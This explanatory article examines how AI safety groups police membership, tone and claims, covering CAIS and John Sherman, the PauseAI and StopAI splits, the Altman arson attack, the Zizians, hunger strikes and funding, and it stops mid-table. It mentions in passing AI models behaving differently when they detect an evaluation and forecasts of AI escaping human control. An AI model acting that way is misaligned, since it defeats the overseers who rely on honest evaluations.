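# How AI safety organizations draw boundaries between credible concern and fringe alarm

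## What does it mean to separate credible concern from fringe alarm?

AI safety organizations try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Many warn of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and they need scientists, officials and the public to take that warning seriously. In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the Center for AI Safety introduced a prize-winning journalist as its national spokesperson on the subject. According to a forum user called dirk, the center dropped him soon afterwards because he had said that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood the danger.

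A community that separates credible concern from fringe alarm polices itself by controlling its membership, tone and claims. Companies, officials and political opponents also try to influence which warnings are taken seriously, since they all have reasons to want a given warning included in serious discussion or kept out of it. "Fringe alarm" describes the social standing of a warning that is kept out, which may still be true.

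### Boundary-work

The usual name for this activity is boundary-work, a term from the sociology of science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, defined it as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science (to its people, methods, stock of knowledge, values or organization) to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. Scientists choose the traits that make science compare well with a particular rival, and they choose different traits for different rivals.

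John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the later nineteenth century, wanted money, teaching posts and authority for science, but the churches and the engineers stood in the way. The churches held power over education and over explanations of nature, and many Britons thought engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs without much help from scientists. Tyndall described science as useful, empirical and skeptical when he argued against the clergy. He even encouraged a proposal to direct the nation's prayers at one hospital and compare its death rates before and after, though nobody ran the experiment. When he argued against the engineers, he described science as theoretical, indifferent to profit, and valuable as culture, like Homer's *Iliad*. Gieryn does not call this dishonest. Science is both useful and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasized whichever quality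 helped his case against each opponent.

The quarrel over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh is closer to the AI case, because both sides claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that they could judge character from the bumps on a skull. The city's anatomists and their allies objected that the leading phrenologist, George Combe, had religious and political ambitions, that his theories were too vague to refute, and that he bypassed experts to appeal to popular audiences. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of Logic, the School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section.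 Yet physiological psychologists adopted some ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, phrenology's founder, without ever accepting Combe into their community.

Gieryn's last example is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting open American research, and the Defense Department had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an engineering meeting in San Diego. The panel drew a sharp line between basic and applied science when it argued against such restrictions, saying that universities produce basic knowledge and that the damaging leaks came mostly through equipment sales and espionage. It blurred that line elsewhere in the report, where it argued that basic research underpins America's technological lead and deserved more funding.

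Gieryn used these cases to identify three situations in which boundary-work is likely. When a profession wants to expand its authority into areas held by others, as Tyndall did, it heightens the contrast with them. When it wants to monopolize authority, as the anatomists did, it expels rivals within its ranks by calling them pseudo-scientists, deviants or amateurs. When it wants to protect its autonomy, as the Academy's panel did, it blames outsiders for bad consequences.

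All of this carries over fairly easily to AI. "Doomer", a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe, works much as the charge of pseudo-science did in Edinburgh. The protective kind of boundary-work appeared after someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, with an incendiary weapon on 10 April 2026. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned all violence and explained how little connection the suspect had to the protest group. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Calling the statement boundary-work is not an accusation, because a statement can draw a boundary and still be accurate in every detail.

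### Why no single test marks the fringe

Philosophers have not found a reliable test for whether a warning deserves a scientific hearing. They call the search for one the demarcation problem. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it could conflict with some possible observation. Larry Laudan objected in 1983 that this standard counts cranks' claims as scientific even when they are plainly false. Astrology, for example, has made testable predictions that failed. Thomas Kuhn proposed that science is marked by the routine solving of puzzles within a shared framework, but Popper answered that astrologers solve puzzles too. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to social norms such as open sharing and organized skepticism. By the time Gieryn wrote, other researchers had found that traits once thought distinctive of science also appeared in activities nobody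 calls scientific, or were missing from real laboratories.

Laudan concluded that separating science from non-science was a pseudo-problem and that people should ask whether a belief is well founded rather than whether it is "scientific". Some philosophers disagree, including Sebastian Lutz, who thinks Laudan asked for too much by wanting a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Gieryn noted that funding agencies and journal editors still draw the line routinely.

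Warnings about AI fit the proposed tests especially poorly. A forecast that some future system will escape human control concerns an event with no precedent, and if the forecast is of extinction, nobody would be left to check it. Researchers can test parts of the argument now, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, but the step from those parts to the forecast remains a matter of judgment. So people who call an AI warning fringe are judging it partly on evidence and partly on who is speaking, to whom, and what the listener would lose by agreeing.

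The anatomists had a professional interest in keeping phrenologists out, but they were also right to do it, because phrenology was wrong and Hamilton's measurements counted against Combe. A motive for excluding someone doesn't show that the exclusion was a mistake.

### Membership, tone and claims

A group can police its membership, by deciding who may belong to it or speak for it, and its tone, by deciding how frightened, angry or certain it may sound. Pause AI US does both. Fortune (2026) reported that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that nobody associates it with extreme views.

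Policing claims means deciding which propositions the group will put forward, and it starts with defining the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out a simple account on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. That would include work on biased hiring software. They argue that this account fits poorly with how safety researchers and organizations talk, since many of them describe the field's goal as preventing catastrophe from future systems. The choice of definition affects which concerns are treated as central and which are left to other fields.

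Groups can apply these controls separately, and some withhold more information than others. A group can keep a claim and change the speaker, as the psychologists did with Gall's ideas, or keep the speaker and ask for a calmer voice. A researcher who states a 10% chance of disaster in flat language still gives the audience the number, but if the researcher omits it for fear of sounding strange, the audience probably doesn't know that anything is missing.

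Such screening can produce false alarms, when the community lets through warnings that turn out to be wrong, and missed warnings, when it excludes or softens ones that turn out to be right. The history of technology has plenty of both. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, recalls critics who thought that radio was keeping children from their homework and that television would vulgarize American culture. Frazier observes that later generations have admired some such skeptics and laughed at others, including the people who worried about Y2K, the expected failure of computers at the start of 2000.

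Y2K is hard to classify as a false alarm because programmers spent years repairing the date problem before the deadline. A quiet New Year's Day is what one would expect whether the alarm was false or people heeded the warning. Missed warnings are hard to count because a warning that someone never voiced may leave no record, while a false alarm is public and embarrassing. An organization that learns only from its visible mistakes will tend to become more cautious about what it says, whether or not caution is the better policy. Reducing either false alarms or missed warnings generally increases the other.

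### Credible and warranted

A warning is credible when a given audience believes it or takes it seriously, and warranted when the evidence available at the time supports it. People often confuse the two because, in a well-run field, a warning that is one is usually also the other.

Credibility always depends on the audience. Until about 1820, much of the public accepted Combe as a legitimate scientist while the city's intellectual elite held phrenology in contempt, though he offered both the same evidence. Frazier suggests that the public usually discredits technology skeptics when it realizes that their predictions came from self-interest. That may well describe how audiences behave, but it is a judgment about motive, and a person with a selfish reason to give a warning can still be right.

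Members of the AI safety community draw the distinction themselves. In the thread under dirk's post, one commenter distinguished being respectable from being "Respectable TM", meaning acceptable enough to attract big donors. The commenter applied this to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on existential risk from AI, writing that "MIRI is actually respectable, but isn't Respectable TM." Someone who distrusts MIRI's arguments would assign the labels differently.

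This problem is harder for officials because they can't easily judge the arguments themselves. ANU RegNet, a school of regulation at the Australian National University, has outlined work on when policymakers should defer to researchers who think superintelligent AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The researchers disagree with one another and their arguments are technical, so officials have to rely on signs of reliability such as a speaker's credentials, manner and associates. If audiences decide this way, organizations have good reason to manage those signs whether or not their warnings are warranted, and outsiders may struggle to tell which warnings are.

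### The AI safety community

Nobody carries a membership card. Frazier compares the community to play-dough that takes the shape of whoever held it last, and says that shared concerns, more than any procedure, determine who is in it. Still, its main parts are easy to recognize. There are independent research groups such as MIRI, and safety teams inside the companies that build the most capable systems. There are funders, many of them with ties to effective altruism, a movement that began around Oxford and tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Policy groups advise governments, and protest groups such as PauseAI try to mobilize the public. The acknowledgements of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) give some idea of who gets consulted: its reviewers came from policy organizations including the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, and from companies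 including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. (Plenty of the other reviewers would not call themselves part of the community.)

For most of its history, the AI safety community focused on persuading elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over a decade rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars, through nonprofits and grants, to persuade leading institutions that existential risk from AI deserved their attention. The money created a supply of people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Advocates have lately turned to mass audiences as well. ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views. A tone that suits a Senate office may not suit YouTube, and much of the argument over tone comes from trying to reach both audiences.

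Academic opinion has moved too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers built a separate intellectual ecosystem while most academics regarded their worries as fringe, and how their subject has since become popular. Good manners alone can't explain that change, since AI systems became far more capable over the same years and the evidence changed as well.

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, looks most directly at how the AI safety community holds together. It treats AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The values come from effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority. The study examines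 four sites: web forums together with career advising, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls it an ethnography, a close qualitative description of a group's practices.

Career advisers, forum readers and prize judges can all draw a boundary without expelling anyone. Advisers steer newcomers toward some problems and away from others, readers decide which posts get attention, and judges decide what a good argument looks like. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was pouring money into the field. Some computer science professors who took grants from his fund saw them as ordinary research money and did not look into the ideas behind them. Ahmed also kept meeting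 people who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. People can therefore belong without fully agreeing, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is holding an opinion back.

Navaie connects the study with the field's reliance on trust and reputation, and offers some evidence of why reputation would matter so much. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten papers on alignment, the technical problem of keeping AI systems' goals compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small and had only one coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously, so the authors were not hiding their doubts. But a reader deciding how far to trust such a paper has few outside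 checks to go on, and the authors' reputations are an obvious substitute.

The ethnography describes four sites, so it can't estimate how many people keep quiet to protect their standing. Without a parallel study of, say, climate economists, it can't establish that AI safety relies on reputation more than other fields do. It also doesn't settle whether the warnings are warranted, since a close-knit community with its own prizes might be right. The study appeared in a partisan setting, a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf said of the techno-utopian vision behind much of the field: "It's so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong." A friendlier review process probably lets more errors through. But Metcalf also said that reviewers elsewhere had faulted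 many of these papers for being too negative about the computing community, which, if accurate, is tone policing aimed at the critics.

### What would count as evidence

People disagree about whether self-policing helps those with a justified warning keep their influence or silences justified dissent among them. It could do both, to different people or at different times.

The argument that restraint preserves influence would be stronger if experiments showed that people who hear an alarming version of a message trust it less, or support action less, than people who hear a restrained version. Cases in which a group lost access because of its extreme allies would also support the argument. A careful organization's influence is weak evidence by itself, because the organization's money or contacts might explain it.

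Errors that run in one direction would suggest that a community is silencing concern. If its published estimates keep turning out milder than events, restraint is distorting what it reports, because honest uncertainty should produce errors in both directions. Cases where excluded people turned out to be right also count, provided the evidence at the time supported them, because a lucky guess doesn't show that others were wrong to ignore it. The easily forgotten cases where excluded people turned out to be wrong belong in the same tally.

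No one can yet make such a tally for AI, because the catastrophes in question have not happened and may never. Some outcomes are available from climate science, the nuclear winter debate of the 1980s and several public health disputes. In each, scientists argued over how strongly to warn, and enough time has passed to compare at least some of their claims with later events or research.

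## Who is kept out of AI safety organizations, and on what grounds?

An AI safety organization can cut ties with someone by firing them, publicly disavowing them, banning them from its forum or ending their funding. It can also screen people out in advance by considering only those with certain credentials. It may object to a person's conduct, to whom the public associates them with, or to an opinion they hold.

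In the best-documented cases, people were expelled mostly for their conduct or for talk of violence, which is harder to classify as conduct or opinion. None was expelled merely for thinking extinction too likely. Opinions seem to matter more in decisions that leave little record, such as what a foundation funds or which subjects count as AI safety.

### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman in 2025 to reach people who don't read policy papers. Its announcement listed a Peabody Award, a duPont-Columbia Award and a national Emmy, but no technical qualification. His podcast, *For Humanity*, had gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. The center also planned video advertisements, work with influencers, and new shows that would draw on humor and parental instinct. In the same announcement, Sherman said that extinction from AI meant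 "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". The center chose to publish that line, so it evidently didn't treat graphic language about the danger as grounds for exclusion.

Then clips from the podcast began to circulate. In them, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Sherman said people's "proper reaction" to the AI race would be to go to laboratories around the country and "burn them down." The center parted with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, and said the "connotation" of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that when people find out AI is putting their lives at risk, the reasonable reaction is to shut it down.

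On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that the center had given in to a pressure campaign. The critic thought it should seek the truth and ignore status games, and that giving in was also bad public relations because it implied the campaigners had a point. Another member wondered why the center had hired him if this was a firing offense. A third guessed that the center was protecting its appeal to big donors, as one of perhaps two groups that can attract such donors while talking openly about existential risk.

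Others defended the decision, or at least understood it. One thought people should say what Sherman had said, but perhaps from an organization that didn't need allies to pass legislation. Another argued that a public speaker has to consider the most unstable person listening. Opponents replied that incitement under American law requires a call for violence in the near future, which Sherman had not made. They were probably right about the law, though an employer can hold its spokesperson to a stricter standard than criminal law does.

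Sherman's phrase "proper reaction" expresses approval, at least on its face, although the critic had described the remark as a prediction of what the public would do if it understood the risk. A national spokesperson who appears to endorse arson has failed at a central part of the job, so the firing looks more like a judgment on conduct than on opinion. The complaint about a pressure campaign may still be accurate, because the center seems to have acted only after other people spread the clips, though it could have listened to the podcast before then.

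After the center fired him, Sherman could no longer speak under its name, and it lost access to his audience. He became president of the AI Risk Network and runs a nonprofit, GuardRail Now. Transformer reports that he still describes AI in intense terms.

### From PauseAI to StopAI

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. Holly Elmore leads a separate American organization, PauseAI US. Two early participants, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to use civil disobedience. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Elmore as saying, "I kicked them out." The two men founded StopAI in 2024.

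PauseAI US later explained that it had not let Kirchner's group do illegal things such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. The two groups split over method, although both think advanced AI threatens everyone. They had cooperated on a protest in February 2024, when Kirchner was organizing under the name "No AGI" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). PauseAI US volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organizers inspect the signs at a protest and reject some, such as those that show blood, and they assign a volunteer to keep the crowd from blocking the sidewalk.

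StopAI itself soon expelled Kirchner. By its own account, in November 2025 he assaulted a member who had refused him access to funds, and he made statements renouncing nonviolence. The victim came to fear that he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. The group also kept him away from the money, told the police and warned security staff at the major AI companies. On 21 November members found his home unlocked and no sign of him.

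OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors that day. According to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, an internal message alleged that a man from StopAI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees." A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no sign of active threat activity, and StopAI said it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner had disappeared, and Goldman reported the following April that he was still missing.

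StopAI disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms", then told him that the group cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he hadn't yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found this far too soft and wrote that the man's time working on AI in any capacity had to be over. The reader also objected to the statement's closing slogan, "We WILL win", on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of being attacked. A complete disavowal would have reassured those people more, but the group was also trying to reach a man it thought might harm himself or others, and permanently excluding him might have made that harder.

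Reichstadter's departure is less clear. StopAI wrote in April 2026 that it had removed both founders in 2025. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) says he left that August amid internal disputes and kept some ties, including a pending trial alongside another StopAI member. In November 2026 police arrested him outside the headquarters of the AI company Anthropic, at a demonstration where StopAI members were carrying signs, though the group had no way to keep him from attending.

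### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The suspect in the April 2026 attack had passed through the online spaces of both groups. Federal prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman, threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes a document, allegedly found on him by officers, that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

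Nobody was hurt in the Molotov cocktail attack on the home of OpenAI's CEO. The federal complaint quotes the accused man on "our impending extinction", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported in May that his lawyer had entered not guilty pleas in state court, where the charges include attempted murder. She said he had been going through a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had charged him excessively.

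Safety groups immediately condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and is PauseAI's largest single funder, responded the same day. In *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "a despicable and utterly indefensible act".

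PauseAI had to explain more, because the suspect had posted messages on its chat server. It said that none explicitly called for violence, but that moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was routine with a ban, but stopped once the group realized that investigators might want them.

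Goldman quotes one of the messages, from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone planning a petition could have written the same thing. StopAI said that he had also joined its forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" After getting a firm yes, he stopped posting, several months before the alleged crimes.

The ban came after the attack, too late to prevent it. It signaled to the public that he didn't belong, though as far as the record shows, he had only ever belonged in the loosest sense. StopAI's earlier answer had a better chance of doing some good, and it did keep talk of violence off the forum. But if the charges are true, it didn't change his mind, and it may have meant that nobody there heard from him again. The moderators can't be blamed much for that, since they had only one odd question to go on.

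Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, thinks disavowals of this kind don't address the problem. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom", and that anxious young followers can become radicals without anyone telling them to attack. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping peaceful groups together with violent ones. He thinks ignoring people's concerns breeds resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behavior. PauseAI similarly says in its own defense that desperate people would act alone without organized peaceful movements.

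Taken to its conclusion, Weiss-Blatt's argument would keep even true claims out of public discussion because of what one listener in a large audience might do with them. Transformer points out that climate activists have told the public for decades that the stakes are existential, without the violence one might expect if such messages reliably made people violent. PauseAI's argument isn't well supported either, because the suspect had access to a peaceful group for about two years and, if prosecutors are right, still turned to violence.

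### The Zizians

The rationalists, a community devoted to clear reasoning that helped build the AI safety field, had cut people off years earlier. They have a hub in the San Francisco Bay Area and a forum called LessWrong. Ziz, a blogger whose legal name is Jack LaSota, used to spend time among them and then came to think some of their institutions deserved protest. One was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character*, by an associate who had started a housing venture on boats with Ziz, describes their attempt in 2019 to hold a "peaceful but annoying protest" at a CFAR alumni reunion.

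LessWrong's moderators banned some of the group for three months after they repeatedly spammed CFAR's question-and-answer thread. One moderator later explained that they had gone far beyond acceptable behavior, but would not have banned anyone for writing up accusations against MIRI, an institution close to LessWrong, even if the accusations were false and emotional. Other LessWrong members were blunter, and one posted a warning that called Ziz's blog openly evil.

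Far worse allegations came later. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes the Zizians, a name given by outsiders, as a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists with links to six violent deaths. WBUR reported in September 2025 that LaSota and two others faced weapons and drug charges in Maryland. Prosecutors had charged another member with killing a landlord in California, and a defendant named Youngblut had pleaded not guilty in a case over the killing of a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. None of these charges had led to a conviction at that point, and a link to the group is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a charge.

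The forum ban was based on behavior anyone could see at the time, so it was defensible before any of the deaths. It is less clear whether shutting the group out made anyone safer. Doing so may have protected the people who stayed but also left the group with fewer friends to argue with.

The deaths still affect how the community judges speech. In the dispute over Sherman, a commenter cited them as proof that ideas from these circles could contribute to killing, and argued that talk of burning laboratories was therefore not just a matter of status. OpenAI's lockdown came within days of that comment.

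### Hunger strikes and blockades

As of December 2026, the AI safety community disagrees about how to treat hunger strikes, which endanger only the striker, and blockades, which break the law but may injure nobody. Rules against violence don't settle either case.

The first hunger strikes came in September 2025. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and delivered a letter asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing the most advanced AI. His protest inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to fast outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for a demand that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, might agree to within a couple of weeks. He also expected protests to become more drastic as people grew more desperate.

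On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police handcuffed at least four of them for blocking the front doors.

A few days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. One is a ratified treaty halting further AI development, and another is a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions. Anthropic could meet one condition on its own by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes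 to human barricades* that Callender was on his tenth day by 2 December.

Anthropic had already warned investors of that possibility in its prospectus for the share sale, and Callender's label would give customers roughly the same warning. The claim is credible enough for a legal document that lawyers had presumably checked, yet many people would see the man repeating it on the sidewalk as part of the fringe, mostly because of his method and position.

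Members of the rationalist and effective altruist forums have given several reasons to discourage hunger strikes. One wrote that people who decide to sacrifice their lives have usually miscalculated, especially when a community that shares their values disagrees with them about the consequences. Another argued that hunger strikes work when the target has a duty of care, as a prison has toward its detainees, whereas Anthropic has no comparable duty toward a stranger outside its office.

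A third objection, aimed at blockades, is based on the unilateralist's curse. When many people independently judge whether an action affecting all of them would do more good than harm, their estimates will vary, and whoever is most optimistic will act. A blockade can therefore go ahead even if nearly everyone else thinks it would turn engineers against safety work or polarize the public.

That reasoning is persuasive when one person's mistake harms everybody, but it would also count against almost any dissenter who acts before persuading the majority. It also works best when people judge independently, and members of a close community share friends, reading and often funders. If forty of them agree that a protest is foolish, that is weaker evidence than forty independent opinions.

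Defenders of the protests mostly reason from history. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argues that campaigners who challenge a profitable industry can have their warnings ignored for years, and that direct action is the usual next step. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that the civil rights movement started small and that its members risked their health. The commenter doubted that existential risk from AI was a serious problem but still defended the strikers, saying that people who see a danger shouldn't wait for the media's permission to protest. Some supporters add that radicals make moderates look reasonable, a claim researchers have tested in other movements.

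Much of this quarrel is about whether to involve the public or keep to the field's older strategy, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game". Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that he opposes a popular movement because it might drop existential risk in favor of causes that draw bigger crowds, and might waste experts' credibility. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answered that Congress will legislate anyway and that organized constituencies will shape the result.

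Grace (2026), a member of the community, agrees with McCoy in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She complains that some of her peers think of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken", and she doubts that involving the public is very dangerous.

Trazzi does not seem to have lost his standing by striking. In March 2026 he organized a march called Stop the AI Race, where Elmore and MIRI president Nate Soares spoke. StopAI also took part, although PauseAI US had said a few months earlier that it did not work with StopAI.

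### Money, credentials and effective altruism

A funder can end a line of work without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, announced that it would stop supporting some causes it had funded through Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety. These included wild animal welfare and the moral status of digital minds. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz said his reasons included reputation and the limits of his own time and attention.

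Nobody working on those subjects had broken a rule. To the extent that reputation decided the matter, they lost funding because their subject sounded strange to outsiders and might make the donor's other grants look strange too. Donors are free to make that choice, and a donor that funds many causes has a real reason to protect its reputation. But this is still screening by association, and it doesn't show whether the work was any good.

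Effective altruism has become a similar liability. Transformer repeats a former Biden official's remark that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as close to Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". The 2022 collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, must also have hurt the movement's reputation. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. Many readers found this surprising because her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy and had joined Anthropic by then. She may simply have been describing her own views, but a company that sells to governments run by either party benefits from keeping its distance from a label that both sides dislike.

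A lack of credentials excludes people less visibly, because they seldom get far enough to be rejected. Transformer cites a survey, then about two years old, that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts what mistakes the community was making. "Being too insular" was among their main complaints.

Some of this filtering is reasonable, since a technical field needs technical people and Leicht has a point that expert credibility is among its best assets. But it also keeps out people with other kinds of knowledge. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded The Frame, an accelerator for people who make videos about AI risk, says he can easily explain the danger to his parents. His fellowship, which Trazzi went through, gives people a way in that doesn't depend on research papers.

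### The border with AI ethics

AI ethics usually means research on harms from existing systems, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. All of it would count as safety research under the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini examined, but many people treat AI ethics and AI safety as rival camps. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, counts more than two sides in the wider argument. She includes Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher and a leading figure in AI ethics, alongside Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns of extinction.

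Ethics researchers object that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is hurting now. Gebru and three co-authors made that argument in March 2023, in reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They also thought the letter flattered AI companies by exaggerating what their products could do. Transformer quotes a complaint from the Brookings Institution that the dominant discussion of AI safety serves institutions in rich countries and favors "abstract future scenarios". Transformer's own examples of people missing from the field include content moderators in Nairobi and women whom strangers have humiliated with fake sexual images.

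Many safety advocates feared that if they took up jobs, privacy or child safety, legislators would address those issues and leave out existential risk. They had some reason for this fear, since Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. But the poll can also support taking up the other issues, because a cause that ranks last may need allies to make any progress.

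Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers by analyzing co-authorship on 6,442 papers from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields, so a few people changing jobs could cut much of the contact.

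Researchers tend to write with people who share their training and methods, so a gap in co-authorship doesn't show that either community shut the other out. A similar study of two neighboring branches of medicine might find a comparable gap. But the gap means that most members of each community rarely have to defend their assumptions to a co-author from the other, which makes it easier to keep believing that the other community is unserious.

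In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the mostly peer-reviewed literature on AI safety and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems. They argue that presenting the field as chiefly about existential risk may put off researchers who care about safety but doubt the predictions of extinction. If so, these researchers are kept out because of their opinions without anyone rejecting them, since they read a description of the field and decide it isn't for them.

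Newer protest groups pay less attention to this boundary. In October 2026 an organization called Irreplaceable, whose founders came from climate campaigns, civil rights groups and labor unions, held rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that about two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. An organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke there to a crowd carrying signs that read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

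## How do AI safety organizations decide how alarming to sound?

After an organization has chosen who speaks for it, it has to decide how much of its fear to express. Groups that privately agree about the danger may describe it very differently in public, because some want press coverage and others want access to lawmakers. Five texts from March 2023 to October 2025 cover most of the range, from restrained to alarming.

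### Five public warnings

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, for at least six months, and asked governments to force them to stop if they did not do so quickly. It wrote that AI systems able to compete with human intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It phrased its most frightening ideas as questions, such as whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and gave no probabilities. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter early.

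Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger. A week later he wrote in TIME that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected "every single member of the human species" to die shortly afterwards. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments willing to bomb a data center that violated the halt.

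In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but no leader from Meta signed. It also lists Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the people who wrote several standard textbooks.

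Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the TIME argument at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book makes the claim in its title, but only about AI built with something like current methods. A book carries endorsements instead of signatures, and an endorser can praise it without accepting its conclusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, recommended the book's proposals to readers but said he was skeptical of its extinction forecast.

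A month later the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) described signatories ranging from AI scientists to celebrities and faith leaders.

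| Text | Claim | Stated confidence | Demand | Who signed or endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
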